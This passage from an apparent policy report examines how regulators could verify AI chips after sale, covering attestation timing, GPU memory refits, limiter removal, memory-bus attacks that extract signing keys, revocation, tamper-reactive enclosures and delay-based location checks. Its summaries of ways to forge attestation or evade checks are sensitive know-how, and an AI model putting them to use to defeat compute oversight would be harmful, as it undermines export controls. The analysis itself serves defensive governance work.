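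If the margin is negative, the evidence shows only that the computer "was trustworthy". In one experiment, real security hardware ran against a driving simulator, and the maximum age of the evidence was set to the time left before the vehicle arrived. A model that ignored the security hardware would have allowed every combination of speed, distance and evidence age considered. With the measured hardware, only three-quarters were acceptable, and the rest all failed because the evidence was stale, not because the decision came too late. Lengthening the interval between reports, within the range the verifier permitted, did about as much harm as making the decision five times slower.

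The three-quarters figure does not carry over to data centres, because traffic lights have deadlines of seconds and the policy of tying maximum age to the deadline was deliberately strict, but the practice of leaving a margin does. If the hospital accepts evidence up to an hour old and attests the chip at 09:00, it can start a job at 09:50, but it should attest again before 10:00 if the job is still running. An export authority might accept evidence up to a month old.

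### Checking more often

However short the limit, a report covers only an instant. The obvious answer is to keep asking. Suppose the data-centre company changes a chip's firmware for six hours and then changes it back, and the verifier checks the chip once a day at a random time. The chance that the check falls in those six hours is 6/24, or 25%. (It is slightly lower if the change runs past midnight, 23.4% at worst.)

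If the company does this on ten separate days, the chance that it escapes every time is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.06. The verifier therefore has about a 94% chance of catching it at least once. Shorter changes are much harder to catch:

| Length of each change | Chance of catching one change, with one random check a day | Chance of catching at least one of ten, with one random check a day | Chance of catching one change, with 24 random checks a day |
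|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 7% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 35% | 64% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 94% | 99.9% |

A change to many chips is easier to catch than a change to one if the verifier checks each chip at its own random time. If the company alters forty chips for the same six hours, the chance that every check misses the change is about one in 100,000. If the verifier instead makes all forty checks at one random moment, the company has a 75% chance of escaping detection, the same as if it had altered one chip.

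These figures assume that the company cannot predict the check. If it knows the verifier always checks at 03:00, it can install its own firmware at 03:05 and restore the original at 02:55 the next day. The chip is then in the wrong state for almost the whole day with no chance of detection. Random timing does not fully solve this. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that the request has to arrive over a network the attacker can watch, so malicious software can delete itself when it detects the request coming.

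The verifier can respond by setting a deadline of a few seconds. Some settings on the H100, including confidential mode, change only when the GPU resets, so a chip that has to restart before it can give a clean report will miss the deadline. The company can still claim that the network was down, so the verifier has to count a missing answer as a failure, which produces false alarms.

If one check in 1,000 fails because of a bug or a lost message, checking 1,000 chips daily raises an average of one false alarm a day. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be wrongly condemned, and that large AI computers have almost no spare machines. Operators will start to ignore alarms, or stop checking, unless nearly all the failures are real. Services that monitor chips continuously, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, face the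 same trade-off between frequent checks and false alarms.

On small devices, frequent checks also use up the processor. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon worked through the case of a cheap microcontroller that hashes its own 4 kilobytes of program memory, which takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. Suppose that the fastest malicious program needs a million cycles to get in, do its work and delete itself. The device then cannot spend more than a million cycles on useful work between two checks, so its own software gets less than

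1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) ≈ 22%

of the processor's time. The rest goes on checking, and a faster malicious program would make things worse.

### A record of the last change

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, where De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon make this calculation, offers a way out in the protected record that the electricity meter needed. To say precisely what the record must achieve, they define a game between a verifier and an attacker:

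1. The verifier picks a starting time.
2. The attacker takes full control of the device's software, and can run the attestation function as often as it likes.
3. At some later time, the verifier sends a new challenge.
4. The attacker wins if it returns a reply that the verifier accepts as proof of the expected memory contents, although the memory held something else at any moment since the starting time.

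A design is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation does not meet this definition, because an attacker can win every time by restoring the original program before answering, as in the meter example.

RATA-A, the simpler of the two RATA designs, adds a small circuit that watches the signals on the processor's memory lines. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit copies the time from a protected clock into a reserved location. Software can read that location, but any attempt to write there resets the device immediately. The location lies inside the memory that the device measures, so the signed reply covers the time as well as the program. The verifier accepts the reply only if the contents are as expected and the last change came before the start of the period being checked. Reprogramming the device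 by cable does not avoid detection, because the device has to restart afterwards and every restart updates the recorded time.

Many cheap devices have no trustworthy clock, so RATA-B uses the verifier's challenges as timestamps. After a change, the circuit stores the next challenge that arrives. If a later report still contains the challenge from 1 March, nothing has changed since the device answered it. If it contains a newer one, the verifier knows that something changed between the two challenges, though not exactly when. The device must check that each challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise an attacker could change the program and resend the old challenge to restore the old timestamp.

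De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon prove that both designs are secure in this game as long as the underlying attestation system, VRASED, is secure. Anyone who could win the game could also forge VRASED's replies, which would mean breaking its cryptography. The researchers also used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a circuit can reach, to confirm that the circuits obey the rules the proof assumes.

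The proof assumes that the attacker does not alter the hardware, induce faults or extract the key by physical means. It also covers only program memory, so it does not apply to an attacker who leaves the program alone and changes the data it works on.

The RATA-A and RATA-B circuits were built into an open-source copy of the Texas Instruments MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller, on a reprogrammable chip. RATA-A and the underlying attestation system together added about 1.4% to the processor's logic, and RATA-B between 4% and 5%. Attestation is faster when the record shows no change since the last full check, because the device can sign just the 32-byte record. This takes roughly a tenth of the time needed for 4 kilobytes of program memory.

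The record can also show that a group of devices were all in their expected state at the same time. Separate clean reports taken at different times cannot show this, because a malicious program could move from one device to the next ahead of the checks. For each device, the verifier knows when the last change happened and when it sent its own request. If the latest of all the changes came before the earliest of all the requests, every device was in its expected state throughout the time between them. For example, if the last change to any of the 1,000 chips was on 3 February and the first request went out on 1 March, all the chips were in their expected state for those 26 days.

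### What a GPU would need

The MSP430 can run instructions only from its program memory, about 64 kilobytes at most, so the circuit only has to watch that memory. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 gigabytes of memory each, more than a million times as much, and GPUs do not separate programs from data in the same way. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU can execute code from memory that programs can also write to. A circuit that recorded the last write to any memory that could hold code would record changes almost continuously while the GPU was working.

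The idea fits the firmware better, since firmware is small and rarely changes. But the driver reloads part of the H100's firmware each time the GPU starts, and in the microcontroller design, every restart counts as a change. The record would therefore give the date of the last restart, which for most of the 1,000 chips would probably be a few days or weeks ago.

A GPU would instead need to keep a history. At each restart after the sale, it could store a hash of the firmware it loaded and increment a counter that nobody can turn back, both in protected memory that keeps its contents without power. The verifier could then learn, for example, that a chip had started 212 times in a year and had loaded a published Nvidia release 211 of those times. A single check a year would be enough to reveal the exception, and the export authority could then ask about it.

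Only the manufacturer could build this. Gu and colleagues note that GPUs already on the market are effectively fixed and that much of the security firmware is secret, so outside researchers could not easily repeat the kind of proof that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon gave for their small open design. The history would also cover only what happened while the chip had power. The buyer can switch it off and open the case, and the proof does not cover physical tampering.

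It also wouldn't give the export authority any information about the models the company ran, because weights are data that the company can replace many times a day without changing the firmware.

### Attesting a running program

Another line of research tries to attest what a program does while it runs. An attacker can compromise a program that was sound when it loaded by feeding it input that overflows a buffer (a fixed-size area of memory) and overwrites the address to which the program should return. The program then jumps to instructions the attacker chose. These may all be part of the original program, in which case its hash doesn't change.

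In control-flow attestation, the verifier first maps every jump the program can legitimately make. The device logs the jumps it does make, and the verifier looks for any not on the map. This has long been possible for ordinary processors, but it is slow. *RunPBA* (2025) tries to reduce the overhead on microcontrollers by using a feature of recent Arm chips that protects return addresses and restricts where jumps can land, and by reporting attempted attacks when the device next attests.

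WarpGuard, from Nvidia and two British universities, is the first system to do this for a CPU and a GPU together. According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, earlier GPU attestation checked programs only when they loaded. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to log separately, but it runs them in groups of 32 that normally take the same steps. WarpGuard therefore logs one thread per group, and logs more only when threads in a group take different steps.

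WarpGuard also logs each time the CPU starts a program on the GPU, because an attacker might not need to alter any program. In Lindenmeier and colleagues' example, a robot's software has several approved models, and the attacker makes it load another approved model in place of the obstacle detector. Each program's hash is correct, but the robot no longer detects obstacles. WarpGuard's verifier is meant to have a list of the programs that may start at each point.

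WarpGuard was tested on a reproduction of a published attack that overflows a buffer on a GPU and diverts the program into a function it should never call. It let the normal run pass and flagged the illegal jump in the attacked one. Attacks that swap or alter GPU programs were not tested, and the claim that WarpGuard would catch them rests on an argument from its design. In the prototype, a person still has to compare the log of started programs with the list.

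On eight common AI models for tasks such as recognising images, detailed logging cut throughput by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Logging only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. These tests ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 gigabytes of memory for robots and other devices. The paper says the approach also works on servers, but gives no measurements there. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, and special hardware could remove much of it. On CPUs, such hardware keeps the overhead below 5%, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

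Two other limits matter for data centres. Popular AI frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU programs while they run, so the verifier has no map of those programs in advance. The log also sits briefly in GPU memory that the program being checked can write to, so an attacker who finds the log quickly enough could erase the evidence.

WarpGuard also depends on the operating system and the GPU driver being trustworthy. The hospital could perhaps ensure this by running its own operating system in a confidential virtual machine. The export authority could not, because the data-centre company chooses the software and is the party under suspicion. Even a perfect log would show the authority only that each program had followed its own map, not what the program was for.

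## How can hardware be changed after it is certified, and what resists this?

The company that owns the 1,000 chips can change their hardware as well as their software. It can open the servers and replace parts, remove speed limits that the manufacturer set, or wire the chips together into a far larger machine than its licence describes. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly replaced real servers with dummies, but people also alter working hardware, and some factories in China do this as an ordinary business.

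### Graphics cards with twice the memory

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 is a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. After the United States barred its export to China in October 2023, factories there began turning it into a server part. Workers remove the processor and memory chips and solder them onto new circuit boards, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators*. Later refits also doubled the memory, using boards with room for memory chips on both sides instead of one. The upgrade kit costs about $142, not including the extra memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*.

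Buyers pay for the extra memory so they can run larger models. A model with 70 billion weights, each rounded to half a byte, takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on the refitted card but not on the original. TechSpot's *Mysterious 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPU pops up* listed a refitted RTX 4090D, the slightly slower version that Nvidia made for China, at about $2,500. An unmodified 4090D officially cost $1,815. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported that Chinese data centres with idle capacity later sold refitted cards for $2,735 to $5,470. Its *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* reported that a Chinese cloud company rents them out.

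A certificate that listed the memory as 24 gigabytes would have been correct on the day of sale but wrong after the refit. The refit doesn't change TPP, which measures operations and not memory, so an export rule based only on TPP would apply equally to the original and refitted cards. Yet memory matters a great deal for AI. Nvidia made the H200 largely by giving the H100's processor more and faster memory.

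Gaming cards do not produce Nvidia's signed reports, which need a data-centre chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes that people who rent gaming cards instead use software that times the card's memory accesses and treats the pattern as a fingerprint. Replacing the memory chips would probably change the pattern, but the renter could only tell if somebody had measured the card beforehand.

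On an H200, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a workshop cannot easily add more. The workshop could move the whole package to another board, and the chip's secret key would move with it. The chip would still sign valid reports, because the key identifies the chip, not the server around it.

### Limits in drivers, firmware, fuses and contracts

In February 2021, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card with a limiter that detected the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed. Miners had been buying up cards meant for gamers. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the restriction, though it still put limiters on new versions of its faster cards. Mining programmers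 soon recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it.

That limiter's task was difficult because it had to slow the card for one kind of work but not for games. A cap on the speed of the whole chip, or of its links to other chips, doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. How long such a cap lasts depends mostly on where it is implemented.

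A driver runs on the owner's computer, so the owner can keep an old version or alter a new one. Firmware is harder to replace because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an earlier release (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). But if Nvidia had accidentally signed firmware without the limiter, as it did with the driver, the chips would have accepted it. An attacker who disturbs the power supply at the right moment can also make a poorly protected chip accept unsigned firmware.

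Fuses last longest because the factory burns these tiny links inside the chip once, and they contain no software for the owner to replace. When Nvidia offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips in 2022, it said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit. That can be true only if the cap is enforced at a level below anything the owner can reprogram. If the firmware reads the fuse and then applies the limit, an owner who can run altered firmware can make the chip ignore the fuse.

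Contract terms do not physically restrict what buyers do with hardware. Some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Nvidia can sue a customer it can identify, but a second-hand buyer may never have agreed to the terms.

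The difference between drivers and fuses shows most clearly in the cost of removing a limit from many chips:

cost per chip = (one-off cost ÷ number of chips) + work on each chip

Suppose programmers spend $100,000 defeating a limit in a driver, and anyone can then copy their software for free. The cost is $100 per chip across 1,000 chips and $1 per chip across 100,000. If a laboratory has to spend $5,000 on each chip to get around a fuse, the cost per chip doesn't fall as the number of chips grows. A smuggler with two chips might pay that, but a company with 100,000 would need $500 million.

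### Chips in larger groups

Regrouping chips changes nothing inside them. The data-centre company could rent out its 1,000 chips as 125 separate servers, then connect them all for a single training run, and each chip would keep the same key and firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, suggest encrypting the links between chips. Each chip could then read data only from approved partners, and an authority could check the size of the group or cap it. Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this:

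1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. A security processor beside each chip looks up the public keys of the declared partners, or asks an outside authority for permission and receives the keys with the approval.
3. It creates a session key, encrypts it for those partners alone, and sends it to them.
4. The chips encrypt everything they exchange. A device that is not on the list receives only noise.

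To save work, each sender uses one session key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one partner can read the sender's traffic and imitate it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours and can perform 1.98 quadrillion simple operations a second, so encryption would use

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

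of its computing power. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, already encrypts the links between GPUs in confidential mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. It does so to hide a customer's data, not to limit the size of a cluster.

| Change | Does a certificate from the day of sale show it? | Does the chip's own report show it? |
|---|---|---|
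| More memory on a gaming card | No, but it gives a figure to compare | No, these cards do not sign reports |
| Different firmware | No | Yes, on a data-centre chip |
| Different driver | No | No, but the CPU's report can, in confidential mode |
| A speed limit lifted | Not unless someone repeats the speed test | Only if the limit is in firmware or settings that the chip measures |
| A larger cluster | No | Hardly, though it can list the switches the chip connects to |

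### Repairs and delta certificates

Some changes are legitimate. If one in twenty of the 1,000 chips fails in a year, technicians will replace about 50. An inspector who treated every difference from the original paperwork as tampering would raise about one false alarm a week.

The Trusted Computing Group has a certificate format for recording hardware changes. The manufacturer signs a platform certificate that lists a computer's components with their makers, models and serial numbers, and ties the list to a secret key in a security chip on the main board. When someone later changes the machine, a delta certificate lists the parts they added, removed or altered, and refers back to the original. If someone replaces a failed GPU, for example, the delta certificate removes its serial number from the list and adds the replacement's. A checker who starts with the original list and applies each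 delta certificate in order should arrive at exactly the parts now in the computer.

NIST's guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), demonstrates the method on ordinary laptops and servers. The manufacturer creates the record, the buyer compares it with the machine on delivery, and the buyer's staff repeat the comparison while the machine is in use.

The guide is for organisations that own their computers and worry about their suppliers, whereas the export authority trusts the manufacturer and worries about the owner. If the data-centre company signs its own delta certificates, they establish only what the company has declared, much like an end-user statement. They would be stronger evidence if only Nvidia or an approved repairer could sign them, and only after receiving the broken chip. The authority would then have a record of all 50 replacements and of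 where the 50 old chips went.

The comparison also relies on serial numbers that the parts supply to inventory software, and altered firmware might change those numbers. A checker can solve this problem for the GPUs by requesting a signed report from each one.

### The owner as attacker

In 2025, researchers showed that the owner of an Intel or AMD server processor can cheaply steal the keys that its trusted execution environment uses to sign attestation reports. The report on a confidential virtual machine depends on this environment.

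In these attacks, the attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. Server processors encrypt the same data the same way every time, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets, including the key that signs attestation reports. Battering RAM, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that KU Leuven says costs less than €50. WireTap, which appeared at about the same time in September 2025, needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

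In October, the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, again report a cost of under $1,000, for equipment that a hobbyist can assemble from second-hand parts. An earlier estimate for such equipment was $170,000. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who works on such systems, gives about 15 minutes.

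Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from any GPU. Nvidia's report did not tie the GPU to the virtual machine using it, so they could present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own and run the customer's work with no protection. If the data-centre company did this to the hospital, a random challenge would not help, because the borrowed GPU is genuine and can sign a fresh number.

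Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did not even need to open the machine. They studied AMD's server processors of the generation called Milan, which date from 2021. AMD had designed these so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger reports from newer firmware. In simplified form, the chip holds a root secret and derives a signing key for each firmware version, numbered from 0 to 255:

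key for version v = root secret, hashed (255 − v) times

Each firmware version's key comes from hashing a root secret, 245 times for version 10 and 235 times for version 20. An attacker who takes over version 10 would have to reverse the hash ten times to get version 20's key, which is not feasible. But an attacker with the root secret can calculate every key. Shen and Qin used an old flaw to run their own code in the chip's security processor. AMD had protected the fuses that hold critical secrets against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the root secret. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including versions the chip had never run. The attack requires full control of the server, which an owner has.

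### How the chipmakers replied

Goodin reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Because of this exclusion, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves the company's position unchanged. In response to the two earlier DDR4 attacks, Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* had pointed customers to an optional mode that adds memory integrity checks. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that a full defence would add significantly to the cost of ownership. Nvidia said that physical controls, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

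The exclusion is not always easy to find in the companies' marketing. Goodin quotes Nvidia elsewhere claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents from one of the largest cloud companies. The forum post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control, so an outsider would struggle to reach a memory slot. These controls don't reassure the export authority, because the guards work for the company it suspects. Research that builds on attestation often excludes physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of AI models, trusts the H100 hardware and puts both memory-bus attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs out of scope.

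### What revocation can repair

A verifier sees the chip's message but not the chip. An attacker can copy the random number from the request and the expected measurements from the manufacturer's website. Only the signature requires the secret key, so an attacker who has the key can forge a report that passes every test a true one does. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at Intel's highest trust level.

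The manufacturer can respond by revoking the key's certificate. The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that issued fake reports signed with a genuine key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone who checks reports to download a copy made after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. With the new list, the bot's reports should fail, but the sample checking tool that came with the bot contains a copy of the old list and still accepts them. A hospital that had last refreshed its list on 8 November would also have accepted them.

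Intel knew that key had been extracted because the researchers disclosed it publicly, which a smuggler would not do. Revoking a key also leaves the weakness that exposed it in place. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM, and Chuang and colleagues say the same of current Intel processors. The owner of such a machine could therefore extract the next key. If the flaw is in firmware, the manufacturer can issue a new version and verifiers can stop accepting the old one. On AMD's Milan chips, this repair fails if the attacker already has the root secret.

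Verifiers could refuse every chip of a vulnerable generation, but this would punish honest owners too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing a flawed generation might cost $120 billion, based on four million H100s at $30,000 each.

Verification is stronger if the verifier knows which keys to expect. Suppose the export authority has a list of the 1,000 chips' keys and asks each chip to sign. To hide the sale of forty chips, the data-centre company would have to extract all forty keys before the chips leave. At 15 minutes per chip, as in the attack on Intel's processors, this would take ten hours. The time per chip therefore matters more than whether an attack is possible at all, and GPU keys may be much harder to extract.

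Some services now accept only processors that they know to be in secure buildings. Intel has proposed a standard way for a site's operator to vouch for its machines. The operator signs a statement about an identifier in the processor. Resetting the processor creates a new identifier, which voids the old statement and any forgeries made under it. This works for a customer who trusts the operator but worries that someone else may have tampered with the processor. It does little for an export authority, because the operator is the buyer and the statement is only another promise from them.

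### Sealed enclosures

If the manufacturer can't trust the owner, it can try to block physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that leave traces of tampering from those that react to it.

An enclosure that reacts to tampering has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Cutting or drilling the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which a sensor detects. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and power supply disturbances. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner unplugs the machine. When a sensor trips, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign reports. Each device could also send a regular "all OK" signal so that inspectors notice if it stops.

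Erasing the keys stops the owner from forging reports, but the chip can still compute. To stop the chip from working at all, the enclosure has to destroy part of it. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this, including a voltage surge and many antifuses, which are links that close permanently under high voltage. A chip that needs its antifuses open would never run again once they closed. The designer has to build antifuses into the chip, but a manufacturer could add a circuit that produces the voltage surge to existing boards.

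Another approach needs no battery. The device calculates its key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key. However, calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop a fast attack unless the device also has active sensors.

AI chips are awkward things to seal. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to get through the walls while probes do not. Chips also fail, and nobody should be able to open a sealed box to replace one. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing within a year, the chance that at least one fails is

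1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% in a box of eight

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 98% in a rack of 72.

Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit each chip closely, but the operator must either include spare chips or lose computing capacity as chips fail.

Makers of security equipment have sealed smaller devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They could not estimate the cost of breaking each additional device, which would determine whether the attack is worthwhile for an owner with thousands of chips.

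### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne's enclosure is half of a larger proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the other half, a small guarantee processor inside the enclosure with the AI chip. This processor reads the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, checks them against agreed rules, and signs a statement of the result. A developer could show, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a set amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

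The guarantee processor can also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. These rules can change only if specified parties approve, which could be the owner alone or several governments together. For example, the device could require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip from working if the owner didn't install it, which would make the certificate more like a licence that expires.

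Whoever controls the updates can then switch off the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that such enforcement tools invite abuse, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection, so buyers can check that it contains no hidden controls.

Their overview says that the devices must resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries" and that some variant of the proposal is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that today's enclosures fall short of the standard that a treaty between rival states would need. Domestic regulation requires less protection, because a company would find it harder than a state to hide a large effort to break the devices.

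Baker and colleagues list six difficulties in trusting the security features of AI chips. The FlexHEG design handles some of them much better than others.

| Difficulty | What Baker and colleagues point to | What FlexHEG offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's comparable features | A new design | An early prototype measures power use; the full design has no record |
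| Weak security practice | Little testing by outside experts; no separate security module in Nvidia's GPUs | A small, open processor that anyone can test | Someone has to pay for the testing |
| Speed before security | Makers give up security for performance and early release | A processor separate from the AI chip | If it sits on the data path, it has to keep up with the traffic |
| Distrusted suppliers | A rival state may have designed or made the chip | Scans of random samples; processors from three makers that vote on each result | All sides have to watch the manufacture |
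| Hostile premises | The owner controls the building and the network | The sealed enclosure | States can probably break it |
| Few repairs after sale | Flaws in silicon stay for good | Regular firmware updates | Flaws in the enclosure or the processor's circuits stay too |

Baker and colleagues place FlexHEG among their "off-chip" layers. They think devices outside the AI chip avoid the worst of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. But such devices have to infer from outside what the chip is doing, which can lead to errors, and a full system might need millions of them.

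A separate security processor also has limits. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a dishonest factory can compromise a central security component, and a component that monitors only part of the system can miss malicious parts elsewhere. Laboratories that analyse failed chips also have equipment that can read secrets directly out of circuits. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, describes most defences for AI chips as fixes for known attacks, with little guarantee against attacks discovered after the chips are in use. An enclosure that passes every test in 2026 would still have to withstand the tools available in 2031.

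Time is also short, because Petrie and Aarne were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the design into their chips, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the reports came out, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Replacing the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster, would be quicker and might not need the chipmaker's help, but an attacker could separate the card from the chip more easily than a built-in part.

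If the aim is only to verify what the owner has done, Petrie and Aarne argue, the enclosure doesn't need to destroy anything. It only has to show that someone has opened it, and an inspector has to check it in person. Inspectors who examined a random sample would rarely find a single opened enclosure, but an owner who wanted to train a large model in secret would have to open hundreds, and even a small sample would almost certainly include one of those.

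## Can chips be checked continuously for location and use?

An inspector has to travel to see whether somebody has opened an enclosure, but a server can query a chip over the network at any time. A GPU's signed report doesn't include the chip's location or what it is being used for, the two things the export authority most wants to know about the 1,000 chips. Location is the easier of the two to check remotely, because no signal travels faster than light.

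### Distance from delay

Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre-optic cable in a millisecond. Suppose a server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends a chip a message and has the reply back after 10 milliseconds. The signal cannot have spent more than 5 of them travelling in each direction, so

maximum distance = (10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than the distance calculated from its response time, because cables don't run straight, routers delay messages, and every millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 100 km to the result.

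The chip's owner can delay a reply by any amount, but cannot make it arrive before light could have carried it. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one whose owner is stalling. To show that chips are not in China, the authority has to put landmarks where the chips are allowed to be and require quick replies. A landmark in Shanghai would not help, because the owner of a chip hidden next door could delay its replies.

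*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip for its data centre in Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. Using real network measurements, IAPS puts the one-way signal time at 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out all of China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km, a range that includes all of Japan and most of China. The authority couldn't conclude that the chip was in China, but it would know that the company had failed to rule it out.

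The buyer in Shanghai could not fake the Tokyo result over a cable, but could with a radio or laser link. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight private cable would take 6.8 milliseconds each way, which is too slow. A radio or laser link could take about 4.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough, because light travels through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. An authority worried about such links could use the higher speed in the formula, but the Tokyo chip's limit would then be 1,400 km and would no longer exclude Shanghai. IAPS expects honest chips to fail the stricter formula often, perhaps more than half the time, because ordinary internet traffic is too slow to pass it.

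Ordinary traffic can be very slow. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow limits the distance to 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

Chip owners can't send signals faster than light, but they can reduce the extra delay of a slow route by renting unused "dark" fibre. This matters most near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, and IAPS estimates that a dedicated line between them would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would have to require a response within a millisecond. An attacker who broke into the landmarks could report any response times.

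### Proving which chip replied

Each reply to the landmark has to carry the chip's own signature over a random number that the landmark has just sent. Otherwise the company could leave a cheap server in Tokyo to reply and ship the chips to Shanghai. The timing and the signature also have to belong to the same exchange, or the server in Tokyo could answer the timing test itself and forward the identity test to Shanghai.

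An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could therefore defeat the location check by installing the key in the decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its manufacturing irregularities instead. A program makes many parts of the GPU race to read and increase a single counter, and records the order in which they reach it. The order differs from chip to chip. It also depends on a random number that the verifier supplies, so the owner can't reuse one answer. The manufacturer would record each chip's answers to many such numbers before sale, and the verifier would later pick a number it had not used.

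Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200s and ran the program 480 times. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. The test was small, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes.

The program's running time is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the delay. An owner who made the program run just 1% faster, by overclocking the GPU or some other means, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Fingerprints could therefore show that the right chip had answered, but the program would need to be much shorter or more predictable before the method could also show where the chip was.

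### Cost, and chips in boxes

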